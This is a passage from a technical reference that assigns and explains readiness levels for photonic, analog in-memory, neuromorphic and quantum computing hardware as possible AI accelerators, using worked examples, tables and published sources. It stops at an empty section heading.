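Researchers describe the maturity of photonic computing in words. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri et al., 2025), which draws on more than 40 research teams, sets out what it would take to turn brain-inspired computing with light from a "primarily academic pursuit" into a technology with economic impact. It lists standardized performance tests among the field's main challenges. Without them, assessors will continue to struggle to compare different developers' results.

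### A niche rating and a frontier rating

The two ratings below are this reference's own judgments, made by applying the evidence rules for TRLs and MRLs to public information available in early December 2026. No independent team has inspected the hardware for these ratings. Both are for Q.ANT's second-generation card, the best-documented photonic processor in use outside its maker's laboratory.

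| | Niche rating | Frontier rating |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Small neural networks and scientific calculations in computing centers | Serving a frontier model in a data center |
| Assumed production | A few hundred servers a year | 20,000 cards a year |
| TRL | 7 | 4 |
| Technology that limits the TRL | The optical chip | The optical chip and its converters |
| MRL | 6 | 4 |
| Technology that limits the MRL | The optical chip | The packaging of optical and electronic chips |

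The niche TRL is based on the installation at LRZ, a working computing center whose chairman says the evaluation uses real production workloads. Such a pilot can support level 7, but a strict assessor could reasonably choose level 6 because the published measurements come from Q.ANT's announcement and not from a report by LRZ. Level 9 would be premature because Q.ANT offers the server "for evaluation" and there is little public sign that any customer depends on it for ordinary work.

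The optical chip limits the niche rating because the rest of the server is mostly familiar parts. Q.ANT makes the chip from a thin film of lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties change quickly when a voltage is applied. Long-term records of accuracy and failures from LRZ or Jülich would be stronger evidence for a higher TRL than another speed test.

The same chip limits the niche MRL. Q.ANT makes it on a pilot line in Stuttgart that, according to Peddie, can start 1,000 wafers a year. Those wafers yield 50,000 to 60,000 chips, but that output is enough for only 100 to 500 servers. Packaging and testing losses could explain part of the gap, as could the number of chips in each server. Q.ANT has made complete systems on production equipment and delivered them to several sites, which supports MRL 6. To reach MRL 7, it would have to show that trained operators can build the cards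 without help from the development team, and to reach MRL 8, that the line meets its yield targets.

The frontier rating is level 4 because the image generator is a small but complete network. The language model in Chicago does not raise the rating, because part of the computation ran on a GPU. The limiting technology is the optical chip and its converters, which would have to be thousands of times faster without using thousands of times the power.

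Lightmatter's processor has the speed that Q.ANT's card lacks, but its frontier rating is also 4. An assessor who accepted BERT as a scaled-down frontier model could raise the rating to 5 if Lightmatter provided results from several processors over hundreds of hours and let outside experts check the raw data.

The frontier MRL is 4 because the product to be manufactured does not exist yet. A card fast enough to serve a frontier model would need a new design, with far more optical elements and many more connections to the electronics. Liu and colleagues list yield, packaging and long-term control of precision among photonic computing's unsolved problems. Lightmatter has arranged volume manufacturing with a foundry and a packaging company, but by MITRE's standard a partnership is only an early signal until it delivers processors.

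Q.ANT plans to sell systems that combine its two latest processors in the second half of 2027. Buyers could then perform the test that level 5 requires by running a complete language model on several cards for hundreds of hours, using light for the matrix multiplications.

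## Rating analog in-memory and neuromorphic chips

Analog in-memory and neuromorphic chips both keep a neural network's weights close to the circuits that use them, and surveys often treat the two as one field. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists Intel's Loihi 2, which is entirely digital, alongside IBM's analog chip Hermes as neuromorphic, although Hermes runs ordinary neural networks without pulses. The two kinds need separate ratings because the main obstacle for analog chips is their memory cells, while for digital neuromorphic chips it is software.

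### Multiplying with conductance

An analog in-memory chip arranges its memory cells in a grid, with one cell wherever a row wire crosses a column wire. Each cell's conductance, which is how easily it lets current through, represents a weight. The chip applies a voltage to each row to represent an input. Ohm's law gives the current through each cell, and by Kirchhoff's current law the currents on a column wire add up. The current at the end of column *j* is therefore

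*I*ⱼ = *G*₁ⱼ*V*₁ + *G*₂ⱼ*V*₂ + … + *G*ₙⱼ*V*ₙ

Suppose a column has two cells with conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The cells pass 2 and 3 microamperes, so the column delivers 5 microamperes. All the columns work at once, so a grid of 256 by 256 cells performs 65,536 multiplications in one step. Conductance, like light intensity, cannot be negative, so a negative weight needs a second cell, whose current the chip subtracts.

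As in photonic processors, the converters at the edges of the grid use much of the energy. Resistance in the wires also weakens the signal as it crosses the grid. Sadoun, Farsa and colleagues (2026), in *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors*, put the practical limit on grid size at about 256 to 512 rows. Designers therefore have to spread a large model over many grids, each with its own converters.

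A language model's attention step fits this scheme badly. It compares each token with earlier ones by multiplying two sets of numbers that both depend on the user's text. Neither set can be stored in the cells beforehand, and rewriting nonvolatile memory cells for every token would be slow and wear them out, so many designs use digital circuits for attention.

### The errors that decide the rating

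Programming error is the difference between a cell's intended and actual conductance. Sadoun and colleagues give a typical spread of 5 to 30 percent for memristors, cells whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to them. If the second cell in the example came out at 33 microsiemens, the column would deliver 5.3 microamperes, 6 percent too much.

In a neural network, making a column longer typically does not reduce the relative error of its total. Suppose a column adds *n* products of similar size *a*, each with an independent error of 10 percent. The combined error is about 0.1*a*√*n*. Because the weights are both positive and negative, the products largely cancel, and their total is typically about *a*√*n*. The relative error therefore stays near 10 percent however long the column is. If every product were positive, the total would be *na*, and the relative error for 256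 cells would be only 0.6 percent.

Drift is a slow change after programming. It matters most in phase-change memory, which stores a weight by melting or crystallizing a speck of glassy material. The conductance falls roughly as

*G*(*t*) = *G*(*t*₀) × (*t*/*t*₀)^(−*ν*)

where *t*₀ is the time of the first measurement and *ν* describes how fast the cell drifts. If *ν* is 0.05, a cell loses about 30 percent of its conductance between the first minute and the end of the first day. The chip can multiply all its outputs by one correction factor, but the cells drift at different rates. After a correction based on 0.05, a cell with a *ν* of 0.04 would be 8 percent too high, and one with a *ν* of 0.06 would be 7 percent too low.

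Noise varies from one reading to the next, so a stored correction cannot remove it. Averaging four readings halves random noise but takes four times as long.

Precision is also limited. Katti and colleagues report 3 to 5 bits per cell, or 8 to 32 levels, for one promising new type of memory. A designer can build an 8-bit weight from two 4-bit cells, with one storing multiples of 16 and the other storing the remainder. But an error of half a level in the first cell equals eight levels of the second, so the extra bits help only if the first cell is very accurate.

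### How training and calibration help

Engineers reduce programming error by writing a cell, reading it back and adjusting it until it is close enough to the target. They can also make the network more tolerant of error through noise-aware training, in which a GPU adds random errors to the weights while the network learns. The resulting weights still work when they are slightly wrong.

Natalino and colleagues describe a trade-off between two ways of fitting a network to analog hardware. A developer who trains on a software model of the chip can copy the result to many chips, but the software never matches a real chip exactly. Training on the chip itself can be more accurate, but it scales poorly to large models and usually needs lengthy calibration, whereas a GPU can switch to a different model within seconds.

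The training method has a large effect on how well language models tolerate analog noise. *ABNAT* (2026) found that this noise shifts a transformer's attention further with each layer. Ordinary noise-aware training may restore the right answers, but through different internal computations. The paper's method also trains the network to keep its attention where it would be without noise, which raised accuracy under noise by 11.28 percentage points in the best case across vision, language and mixed models.

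An analog chip's performance also depends on the model it runs. Most language models generate one token at a time and feed each token back as input, so an early mistake can spread. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several rounds. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) found that their performance degrades more gradually when the weights contain analog errors, because they finalize each token later. Adding rounds makes the output more robust but slows generation. A frontier rating for analog hardware could therefore rise because developers changed their models, even if the chips stayed the same.

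Frontier models are still far larger than the ones in this research. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), earlier studies of language models on analog hardware covered models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The paper proposes splitting larger models between analog and digital circuits. Where researchers only simulated the analog errors, the results support TRL 4 at most.

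### Standard memory and new materials

The type of memory affects the MRL more than the TRL. Mythic, an American startup, stores its weights in flash memory, which factories have made for decades. EnCharge, another American startup, stores weights as ordinary bits in SRAM, the fast memory found on most processors, and adds up the products as electric charge on capacitors built into the chip's metal wiring. The capacitors' values depend mainly on their shape, which factories control well. EnCharge's design avoids drifting weights, but noise and the limits of its converters are still problems.

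IBM's analog chips use phase-change memory, and many university groups use resistive memory, in which a voltage forms or breaks a conducting filament inside an insulator. Katti and colleagues note that TSMC, STMicroelectronics, Intel and GlobalFoundries already offer new memories of these general types, but mostly with one bit per cell. A one-bit cell only needs a resistance that is clearly high or clearly low, so a 20 percent spread may do no harm. The same spread would make many of the 16 levels in a 4-bit cell indistinguishable. A foundry's experience with one-bit cells is therefore good evidence for the materials thread of an MRL but weak evidence for process control.

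Yield figures need similar care. Sadoun and colleagues cite a resistive grid of 128 by 64 cells in which 99.8 percent worked, so about 16 were faulty. At the same rate, a chip with 4 million cells would have about 8,000 faulty ones. Neural networks can tolerate some dead cells, but an assessor would want a test on a chip of that size.

Sadoun and colleagues write that in-memory computing with memristors has reached "industrial deployment", but the examples they list are fabricated chips, which are weak evidence of sales. *Current Opinions on Memristor-Accelerated Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) states that memristor accelerators had not yet achieved commercial success. *Running Conventional Automatic Speech Recognition on Memristor Hardware* (2025) describes memristor hardware as not yet widely available.

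Sadoun and colleagues also argue against memristors. In-memory chips based on SRAM are at least as energy-efficient, and companies already ship them. Memristors could still pack more weights into the same area and hold them without power, which would matter for frontier models because they have so many weights to store.

### What analog chips have run

| Hardware | Memory | Network size or capacity | Accuracy | Efficiency (TOPS/W) |
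|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Hermes | Phase-change | About 4.2 million weights | Close to digital on small networks | 2.48 at high precision, 9.76 at low |
| IBM speech system | Phase-change | 45 million weights on five chips | Close to digital | Up to 12.4 |
| Mixed processor cited by Sadoun and colleagues | SRAM and memristors | Image classifier with under 300,000 weights | Less than 0.45 percent worse | 40.91 |
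| Mythic M1076 | Flash | Up to 80 million weights | Depends on the customer's network | About 6 to 8, from the maker's figures |

The IBM speech system, which Ambrogio and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, is the most demanding of these tests because it ran a complete speech recognizer of a size used in practice. The best efficiency figure comes from the smallest network. Natalino and colleagues warn that many estimates for analog hardware rest on small or partial demonstrations, or even on projections. In 2025 EnCharge announced the EN100, a laptop chip that it says performs more than 200 trillion operations per second, but this announcement is weaker evidence than tests on customers' models would be.

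Hermes is much less energy-efficient at high precision than at low precision. Katti and colleagues compare it with NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 GPU that is less efficient than newer ones, and assign the H100 5.65 TOPS/W. Hermes beats that figure in its low-precision mode and falls well short of it in its high-precision mode. However, the figure uses NVIDIA's peak speed for the H100, which the chip reaches only when it can skip half of the weights because they are zero. Without that skipping, the H100's efficiency is about 2.8 TOPS/W, only slightly better than that of Hermes at high precision.

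Storage is a bigger obstacle for frontier models. Hermes has 64 grids of 256 by 256 weights, so a model with 100 billion weights would fill about 24,000 chips. The same model would fill 1,250 of Mythic's M1076 chips. One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for the same weights at 4 bits each, although it has to fetch them from that memory each time it uses them. An analog chip cannot easily make up for its small capacity by loading one part of a model after another, because rewriting the cells takes time and wears them out.

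Wear is an even greater problem in training, which changes the weights constantly. Sadoun and colleagues put the lifetime of flash at 1,000 to 100,000 writes and that of ordinary metal-oxide memristors at a million to a billion. If a training run changed every weight a million times, flash cells would fail within the first tenth of the run. Chips that keep their weights in SRAM don't have this problem.

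### Computing with pulses and events

A neuromorphic chip typically represents a neuron as a running total. Each incoming pulse, or spike, adds its weight to the total, which gradually leaks away. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse of its own, and resets. Suppose the threshold is 1, each pulse adds 0.6, and the neuron keeps 90 percent of its total from one time step to the next. Two pulses that arrive two steps apart bring the total to 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.6 = 1.09, so the neuron fires. Two pulses ten steps apart bring it to only 0.81, so the neuron does not fire. The timing of the pulses therefore carries information. A neuron that receives no pulses needs almost no computation.

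This method suits event cameras. Each pixel works independently and sends data only when its brightness has changed by more than a set amount. The data give the pixel's position, the time and the direction of the change. Sadoun and colleagues calculate that an ordinary camera with 1280 by 720 pixels produces about 27 megabytes per second at 30 frames per second, even if nothing moves. An event camera pointed at a still scene produces almost no data.

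Event-driven computing saves energy only when few enough inputs are active. Suppose a layer connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons. A chip that processes the whole layer does a million multiplications every time. If only 2 percent of the inputs are active, an event-driven chip does 20,000 operations, but each one uses more energy because the chip has to route every pulse and look up weights in an irregular order. If each operation used five times as much energy, the event-driven chip would use a tenth as much energy overall as the other chip. With 20 percent of the inputs active, it would save nothing, and with 60 percent, it would use three times as much.

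Large language models are usually dense, meaning most of their numbers are not zero. *Future Computing*, a survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom, points out that pulses are also a clumsy way to represent precise values. A neuron that expressed an 8-bit number as a count of pulses could need up to 255 of them. Loihi 2 can put a number into each pulse, which helps with precision but doesn't make a dense model sparse.

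Data centers can also save energy by batching requests. A GPU that serves 100 users at once can fetch a weight from memory once and use it for all 100 requests, which cuts the energy used to fetch weights by 99 percent per request. This leaves less energy for analog or neuromorphic chips to save. A doorbell camera with a single video stream cannot batch this way, so it benefits more from storing weights next to the arithmetic circuits.

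### From sensor chips to Hala Point

Event cameras are the most mature neuromorphic products, and Sadoun and colleagues place commercial sensors at TRL 8 to 9. One such sensor, the IMX636 by Prophesee and Sony, has 1280 by 720 pixels and draws between 5 and 205 milliwatts. But an event camera only supplies data and cannot run a language model, so its rating is weak evidence of how ready neuromorphic processors are.

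Speck, from the company SynSense, combines an event sensor with a small neuromorphic processor. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Speck uses 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks. At the lower figure, a 0.6 watt-hour coin battery would last about five weeks.

Larger systems use many digital chips. Each Loihi 2 chip has 120 cores and stores weights in 8 bits, according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025). The Hala Point system supports up to 128 billion connections between neurons. Intel first installed it at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center. GESDA reports that SpiNNcloud sells supercomputers based on the SpiNNaker designs from Manchester, and Sandia also has one of its SpiNNaker2 systems.

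| System | What it offers | Efficiency | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 and Hala Point | Up to 1.15 billion neurons | 15 TOPS/W per chip | Research on sensing, optimization and small language models |
| SpiNNaker2 | Announced systems of up to 5.2 billion neurons | 6.4 TOPS/W per chip | Commercial machines for research centers |
| Speck | Sensor and processor on one chip | 0.7 to 15 milliwatts in typical vision tasks | Small, battery-powered vision devices |

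The neuron counts come from a chart in *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025). The counts describe capacity, and different chips use different kinds of neuron, so a machine with a higher count is not necessarily more useful.

The test most relevant to frontier AI ran a language model on Loihi 2. The model's weights take only three values (−1, 0 and 1), so the chip can add, subtract or skip a number instead of multiplying. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* describes a model with 370 million parameters and gives preliminary figures of up to three times the throughput and half the energy of language models on a small GPU. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* cites later work with four times the throughput and a tenth of the energy. The comparison was with GPUs for small devices, not the large ones that serve many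 users at once. A model with 100 billion parameters would also be about 270 times as large as the one tested.

Training networks on neuromorphic hardware is less advanced than running trained networks on it. *A highly energy-efficient multi-core neuromorphic architecture for training deep spiking neural networks* describes a design that trains pulse-based networks directly. The paper reports a 20-core demonstration on FPGAs, which are reconfigurable chips that engineers use to test a design before manufacturing it. Most users still train their networks on GPUs and copy the trained networks to the neuromorphic chip.

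Market figures suggest sales are small. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* cites a Yole Group estimate of $28 million for neuromorphic sensing and computing in 2024, with a forecast of $822 million for 2029. Kudithipudi and colleagues cite an earlier forecast of $557 million for neuromorphic chips by 2026. The two sources may define the market differently, but the gap between their figures is a reason to prefer sales records to forecasts.

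### Rival explanations for slow adoption

Kudithipudi and colleagues argue that neuromorphic computing is held back mainly by problems outside the chips themselves. Programs written for one neuromorphic platform rarely run on another, and the field lacks widely accepted benchmarks and a clear winning application. They note that quantum computing has attracted billions of dollars partly because of a mathematical proof that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently, and that neuromorphic computing has no comparable proof. They hope for an "AlexNet moment", named after the image classifier that won researchers over to deep learning in 2012 and needed only two GPUs to train.

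Dylan Muir and Sadique Sheik of SynSense are more optimistic in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies* (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They argue that developers can now train pulse-based networks with standard deep learning methods, and that the shift from analog to digital circuits makes the chips easier to deploy. On this view, the field has solved much of its programming problem and can now focus on selling products at scale.

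Both papers have authors with a commercial interest. SynSense makes Speck, and employees of Intel and SpiNNcloud co-wrote the first paper. The two accounts are partly compatible, since good training tools can exist before customers have a reason to use them. *Event-Based Vision at the Edge* supports the more cautious view. It finds that scarce hardware and limited software still restrict adoption even in vision, the field's strongest area.

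Other researchers blame the chips themselves. Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich, a pioneer of event cameras, writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while digital chips kept improving. Dale, Kazeev and colleagues (2025) write in *AI4X Roadmap* that each electronic neuron takes up too much space for the chips to compete with GPUs at scale. Furber (2023) explains in *Digital neuromorphic technology* that many designers have turned to digital circuits because they behave consistently and can be made in the most advanced factories, although analog circuits are more energy-efficient.

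The software explanation is persuasive for small devices, because the energy savings are real and customers mainly need an easier way to use the chips, but Delbruck's is stronger for frontier models. Better software would make it easier to run a dense model on a neuromorphic chip, but it wouldn't create the inactivity that saves energy. Katti and colleagues also think data centers are unlikely to install neuromorphic chips beside GPUs soon, because the chips lack the necessary scale, software and batching.

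### Niche ratings and frontier ratings

Published ratings for these chips are fairly consistent. Sadoun and colleagues put Loihi 2 and Speck at TRL 6 to 7 and memristor grids at 4 to 5. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* also rates fully analog systems that combine sensing, memory and computing at 4 to 5. Bitkom rates neuromorphic chips at 6 to 7 for inference and 2 to 4 for training. It also gives sensors a "maturity" of 10, although the scale ends at 9.

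Bitkom's split by use is helpful, but "inference" is easily misread. The term covers running any trained network, from a hand-wave detector to a chatbot with millions of users, whereas Bitkom expects most early uses to be in small devices near the sensor.

The ratings below are this reference's own judgments, based on public information available in early December 2026. The niche ratings assume 100,000 chips a year for the M1076 and Speck and a few thousand for Loihi 2. The frontier ratings assume 20,000 accelerator cards a year.

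| Chip and use | TRL | What limits the TRL | MRL | What limits the MRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1076, analyzing images in small devices | 6 | Analog flash cells | 6 | Testing and calibration of the analog cells |
| Mythic M1076, serving a frontier model | 4 | Analog flash cells | 4 | Memory grids with far greater capacity |
| SynSense Speck, detecting movement and gestures | 7 | Software for building networks | 7 | Combined sensor and processor chip |
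| SynSense Speck, serving a frontier model | 3 | Processor | 3 | A larger processor that does not yet exist |
| Intel Loihi 2, research on robots and sensors | 6 | Software for building networks | 6 | Assembly of multi-chip systems |
| Intel Loihi 2, serving a frontier model | 4 | Software and training methods | 5 | A new chip design with more memory |

The M1076 is a finished product that runs complete networks, but no long-term results from customers are public, so level 6 is safer than 7. Hermes would rate lower for the same niche, at about TRL 5 and MRL 4. IBM has measured complete networks on real chips, but no factory has shown that it can mass-produce phase-change cells with many accurate levels.

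Speck gets a niche rating of 7 because it is a commercial product designed for real devices, although a strict assessor could choose 6 because it lacks published field records. If a doorbell maker relied on Speck in its products for a year, the niche rating could rise to 9. The frontier rating would still be 3, because success in doorbells would not be evidence that the chip could run a language model.

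Loihi 2 has a higher frontier TRL than Speck because it has run a small but complete language model. Its frontier MRL is higher than the M1076's because a digital chip doesn't need its individual weights calibrated and can use an established factory process. Its MRL can exceed its TRL because software limits only the TRL.

All three frontier ratings are for serving a model. None of the chips would rate above 3 for training one, because the flash chip's cells wear out and the other two chips have not trained a complete language model.

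To reach a frontier TRL of 5, a developer of analog chips would have to pass the level 5 test on real chips with a complete language model of several billion parameters, and report the accuracy as the cells drift. Intel would need a similar test that compares Loihi 2 with a current data-center GPU handling many requests at once.

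## Rating quantum computers as AI hardware

Published TRLs for quantum computing differ by as much as four levels. Awschalom, Bernien and colleagues (2025) gave some types of quantum computer TRLs of 6 to 7 in a *Science* review, *Challenges and opportunities for quantum information hardware*. Three months later, Vrtiak, Baten and Torres-Knoop (2026) put the whole field at about TRL 3 in *Rethinking Reproducibility in the Classical (HPC)-Quantum Era*.

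Most of the gap arises because the papers consider different uses. The higher levels are based on machines that researchers and students already operate over the internet. Awschalom and colleagues consider these machines fairly mature for research and education, but far from the error-correcting machines that commercial users need. Vrtiak and colleagues, who work for SURF, a Dutch organization that provides computing to universities, studied whether scientists can repeat each other's quantum calculations. They mention level 3 in passing, without making their own assessment. The machines they describe have roughly 50 to a few hundred qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), and errors limit how long a calculation can run.

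Other sources don't settle the matter. *Scientific applications of quantum computing*, an August 2026 review, says that several types of hardware have provided proofs of principle, which suggests level 3. *Progress Toward Practical Areas of Quantum Technology*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says there is no globally recognized, objective assessment of quantum readiness.

### Ratings from two chatbots

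In *Science*, Awschalom and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini to assign technology readiness levels (TRLs) to six types of quantum hardware for computing, simulation, networking and sensing. They say the field has no agreed measures of progress because its main applications are not yet fully known, so they used TRLs as a substitute. They took the ratings from chatbots to get an "external, aggregated view".

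The review warns that terms such as "prototype" and "operational environment" depend on the application, so the levels mainly compare one type of hardware with another and don't measure progress toward the most advanced uses. It also warns that a high level doesn't imply high performance, since even Intel's first commercial microprocessor was at a high TRL in 1971.

Most experts on quantum hardware work on a particular type and may favor it. Unlike them, a chatbot has no personal stake in the ratings, but much of the text it was trained on about the field comes from those same experts and from companies selling quantum computers. ChatGPT and Gemini were also trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessors. Now that the ratings have appeared in *Science*, future chatbots may repeat them as an expert finding.

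The ratings have several weaknesses that make any published TRL hard to use. They cover whole types of hardware, do not specify a machine or test environment, and include no list of critical technologies. The *QC4EO WP3 D3 Machines Roadmap Assessment Report* (2023), prepared for the European Space Agency, took a more conventional approach. Its team combined public information with expert judgment and considered how well each type of hardware suited particular applications. The team did not test the machines either, but a reader can ask its members to explain a rating.

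### Why error correction matters

A quantum computer's rating for any demanding use depends on error correction. According to Awschalom and colleagues, a two-qubit operation in a large superconducting processor succeeds 99.5 to 99.9 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent, the probability that a thousand operations all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 percent. Factoring large numbers or simulating complex molecules would take billions to trillions of operations.

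A fault-tolerant quantum computer spreads each unit of information over many physical qubits, which together form one logical qubit. It repeatedly checks groups of physical qubits for signs of error without reading the information itself. In a common scheme called the surface code, a logical qubit needs

*n* = 2*d*² − 1

physical qubits, where *d* is the code's "distance". A greater distance lets the code correct more errors at once, but the extra qubits also introduce errors of their own. The scheme therefore helps only if the physical qubits are already good enough.

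Google showed that its qubits had passed this threshold. It built logical qubits at distances 3, 5 and 7, using 17, 49 and 97 physical qubits, and the error rate fell by more than half at each step. At distances 5 and 7, the logical qubit had a lower error rate than the best physical qubit on the chip.

Quantum computers are still far from being useful machines. Suppose a logical qubit at distance 7 fails about once in a thousand cycles, and a long calculation can tolerate only one failure in a trillion, so the error rate has to fall by a factor of a billion. If each increase of 2 in distance halves the error rate, that takes 30 increases, and a logical qubit at the resulting distance of 67 needs 8,977 physical qubits. Improving the physical qubits can matter more than adding them. If better hardware reduced the error rate tenfold with each increase, 9 increases would be enough, and a logical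 qubit would need only 1,249 physical qubits.

*Quantum Computing* (2026), a set of recommendations for industry, names Quantinuum's Helios as the largest trapped-ion computer in 2025. Helios had fewer than 100 physical qubits. Awschalom and colleagues estimate that large-scale factoring or chemistry would take thousands to tens of thousands of logical qubits, which means millions of physical ones.

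### Quantum versions of the TRL scale

Two groups have adapted the TRL scale to quantum technology. The German research center Forschungszentrum Jülich defined levels specifically for quantum computers, most of them based on hardware milestones. Purohit, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Building a quantum-ready ecosystem*, summarize Jülich's levels and propose their own, which cover all quantum technologies and stay close to NASA's wording. The two scales diverge from level 3 upward:

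| Level | Jülich | Purohit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Researchers have made imperfect physical qubits | Experiments and analysis show that the concept is feasible |
| 4 | Several qubits work with a conventional control unit | Integrated components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | A small processor works without error correction | The technology works in conditions close to real use; one example is benchmarking algorithms on a prototype processor |
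| 6 | A small processor corrects errors and passes tests with various algorithms | A working prototype runs in a relevant environment, for example on a real-world problem |
| 7 | The prototype solves small but relevant problems | A complete prototype runs in its real place of use |
| 8 | A scalable version passes all necessary tests | The finished system passes rigorous tests, including ethical checks |
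| 9 | The machine beats conventional computers on specific problems | People use the technology in practice; one example is a commercial quantum computing service |

The two scales can give very different levels for the same machine. *What quantum computer to buy?* (2026) cites a 2025 announcement by the American company Rigetti that its 36-qubit computer, built from several chips, was generally available. The computer is at level 5 on Jülich's scale because it is a small processor that does not correct its errors. It could be at level 9 on the scale of Purohit and colleagues, whose examples for that level include commercially available quantum computing services. A stricter assessor might choose level 5 on that scale, because level 9 also requires practical use and, in that assessor's view, running experiments to learn about quantum computers doesn't qualify.

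| Machine | Jülich | Purohit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rigetti's 36-qubit computer | 5 | 5 to 9 |
| Google's error-correcting processor | 5, close to 6 | 4 or 5 |

The two scales can rank the same machines differently. Google's processor rates higher on Jülich's scale because it corrects errors, although it falls short of level 6 because the experiment mainly preserved stored information and did not run a range of algorithms. Rigetti's computer can rate higher on the other scale because outside users have access to it.

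Jülich's milestones are easier to check, but the "specific problems" in its level 9 need not be useful. In 2019 Google announced that a quantum processor had beaten supercomputers at sampling the output of random circuits, a task with little practical value. Researchers later found better methods for conventional computers and closed much of the gap. A rating based on beating conventional computers can therefore fall even if the quantum computer has not changed.

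Purohit and colleagues add a separate scale for commercial readiness. At commercial level 1, a developer shows that the technology could solve an identified problem, and at level 2, that the solution suits a market. At level 3, early users try a basic product. By level 4, the developer has a full product and some early sales, and at level 5, it expands production and sales. Their TRLs 6 and 7 typically correspond to commercial level 4, and TRLs 8 and 9 to level 5.

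Rigetti's computer shows how a fixed match can mislead. If an assessor gives it a TRL of 9 because it is available, the match implies that the company is ready to expand into a large market. Availability alone is poor evidence of that. According to the paper, cost, regulation and a shortage of trained workers can hold back a technology after it reaches TRL 9. An assessor would still need an MRL, because commercial level 5 covers production and supply chains only in general terms.

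The paper also charts estimates, with error bars, of how long several quantum technologies might take to reach TRL 9. These are forecasts rather than measured transition times, and they draw on other reports and roadmaps, including a 2022 conference in Boston that put quantum computing at TRL 3 and quantum communication at TRL 7.

### DARPA's alternative to a single number

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, assesses quantum computers without assigning levels. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative asks whether anyone can build a "utility-scale" quantum computer by 2033, which DARPA defines as one whose computational value exceeds its cost. The program started in mid-2024 and has evaluated more than 20 organizations. Companies pass through three stages:

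| Stage | What the company does | Maximum funding | Active companies on October 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, six months | Describes a useful machine and a plausible way to build it | $1 million | Google, Quandela |
| B, one year | Writes a research plan that covers the risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
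| C | Works with a government team to verify that the machine can be built as designed and will work as intended | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached Stage C through an earlier pilot program. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the other four joined them in October 2026. The six companies use different technologies. For example, Atom Computing traps neutral atoms, IBM uses superconducting circuits, and PsiQuantum uses light.

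A readiness assessment covers the tests a technology has already passed. DARPA also examines the plan for the remaining work, including the risks and the prototypes that would show whether each risk is under control. This approach suits quantum computing because a small processor may work well and still have no practical route to a million qubits. DARPA pays for the work and can examine more evidence than a company would normally publish.

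The stages are not readiness levels, however. Google is in Stage A even though its processor provided one of the strongest demonstrations of error correction, while some Stage C companies have published less. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) explains that companies entered the process at different times. The agency also removes companies from its list between contracts, so a missing company has not necessarily failed.

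DARPA has become more optimistic. In its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (March 2026), managing director Micah Stoutimore said it "now seems likely" that someone will build a utility-scale machine by 2033. In October, the program's page called it "more likely than not" that at least one company would succeed.

That estimate is compatible with every individual company probably failing. If each of the six Stage C companies had an independent 11 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

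1 − (1 − 0.11)⁶ = 50 percent

DARPA bases its estimate partly on different technologies and companies facing different obstacles. But the companies are not fully independent. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft will give Atom Computing algorithm support and error-correction codes, so a flaw in those codes could set both back. If all six companies shared the same decisive obstacle, each would need about a 50 percent chance of success to give the same overall result. A government can use DARPA's estimate to judge whether such a machine will exist, but it needs a separate estimate for any company it plans to buy from.

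DARPA's test also doesn't require a quantum computer to run AI. A machine that earned more than it cost by simulating molecules would pass.

### Getting a model into a quantum computer

AI models are difficult for quantum computers partly because the models contain so much data. A list of numbers called amplitudes describes the state of a group of qubits, and each additional qubit doubles the length of the list. Thirty-seven qubits have 2³⁷, or about 137 billion, amplitudes, so in principle they could represent a model with 100 billion weights.

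Loading the weights into a quantum state is much harder. Unless the weights follow a simple pattern, it takes roughly one operation per weight. Awschalom and colleagues put one cycle of error correction on superconducting qubits at about 1 microsecond. If each operation took a single cycle, which is optimistic, loading 100 billion weights would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. An H100 GPU can read the same weights from its memory, at 4 bits each, in about 15 milliseconds.

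The quantum computer would also have to load the weights repeatedly, because measuring 37 qubits gives at most 37 bits and destroys the state. A program that needs more of the answer must prepare the state and run again. A GPU keeps its weights in memory and can reuse them for every token.

Engineers could load the weights faster in parallel, but would then need about as many qubits as weights. Another proposal is quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a quantum computer look up many stored values at once in a combined quantum state. A QRAM holding 100 billion values would need a similar number of switches that preserve quantum states. Awschalom and colleagues include QRAM in a diagram of a future modular quantum computer, alongside processors, storage and links between modules.

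To break encryption by factoring a 2,048-bit number, a quantum computer has to load only 2,048 bits and then perform billions of operations on them. A language model needs far more data relative to its computation, because it performs only about two operations per weight for each token. A machine that can break widely used encryption might therefore be no help in serving a chatbot.

### Could quantum computers speed up AI?

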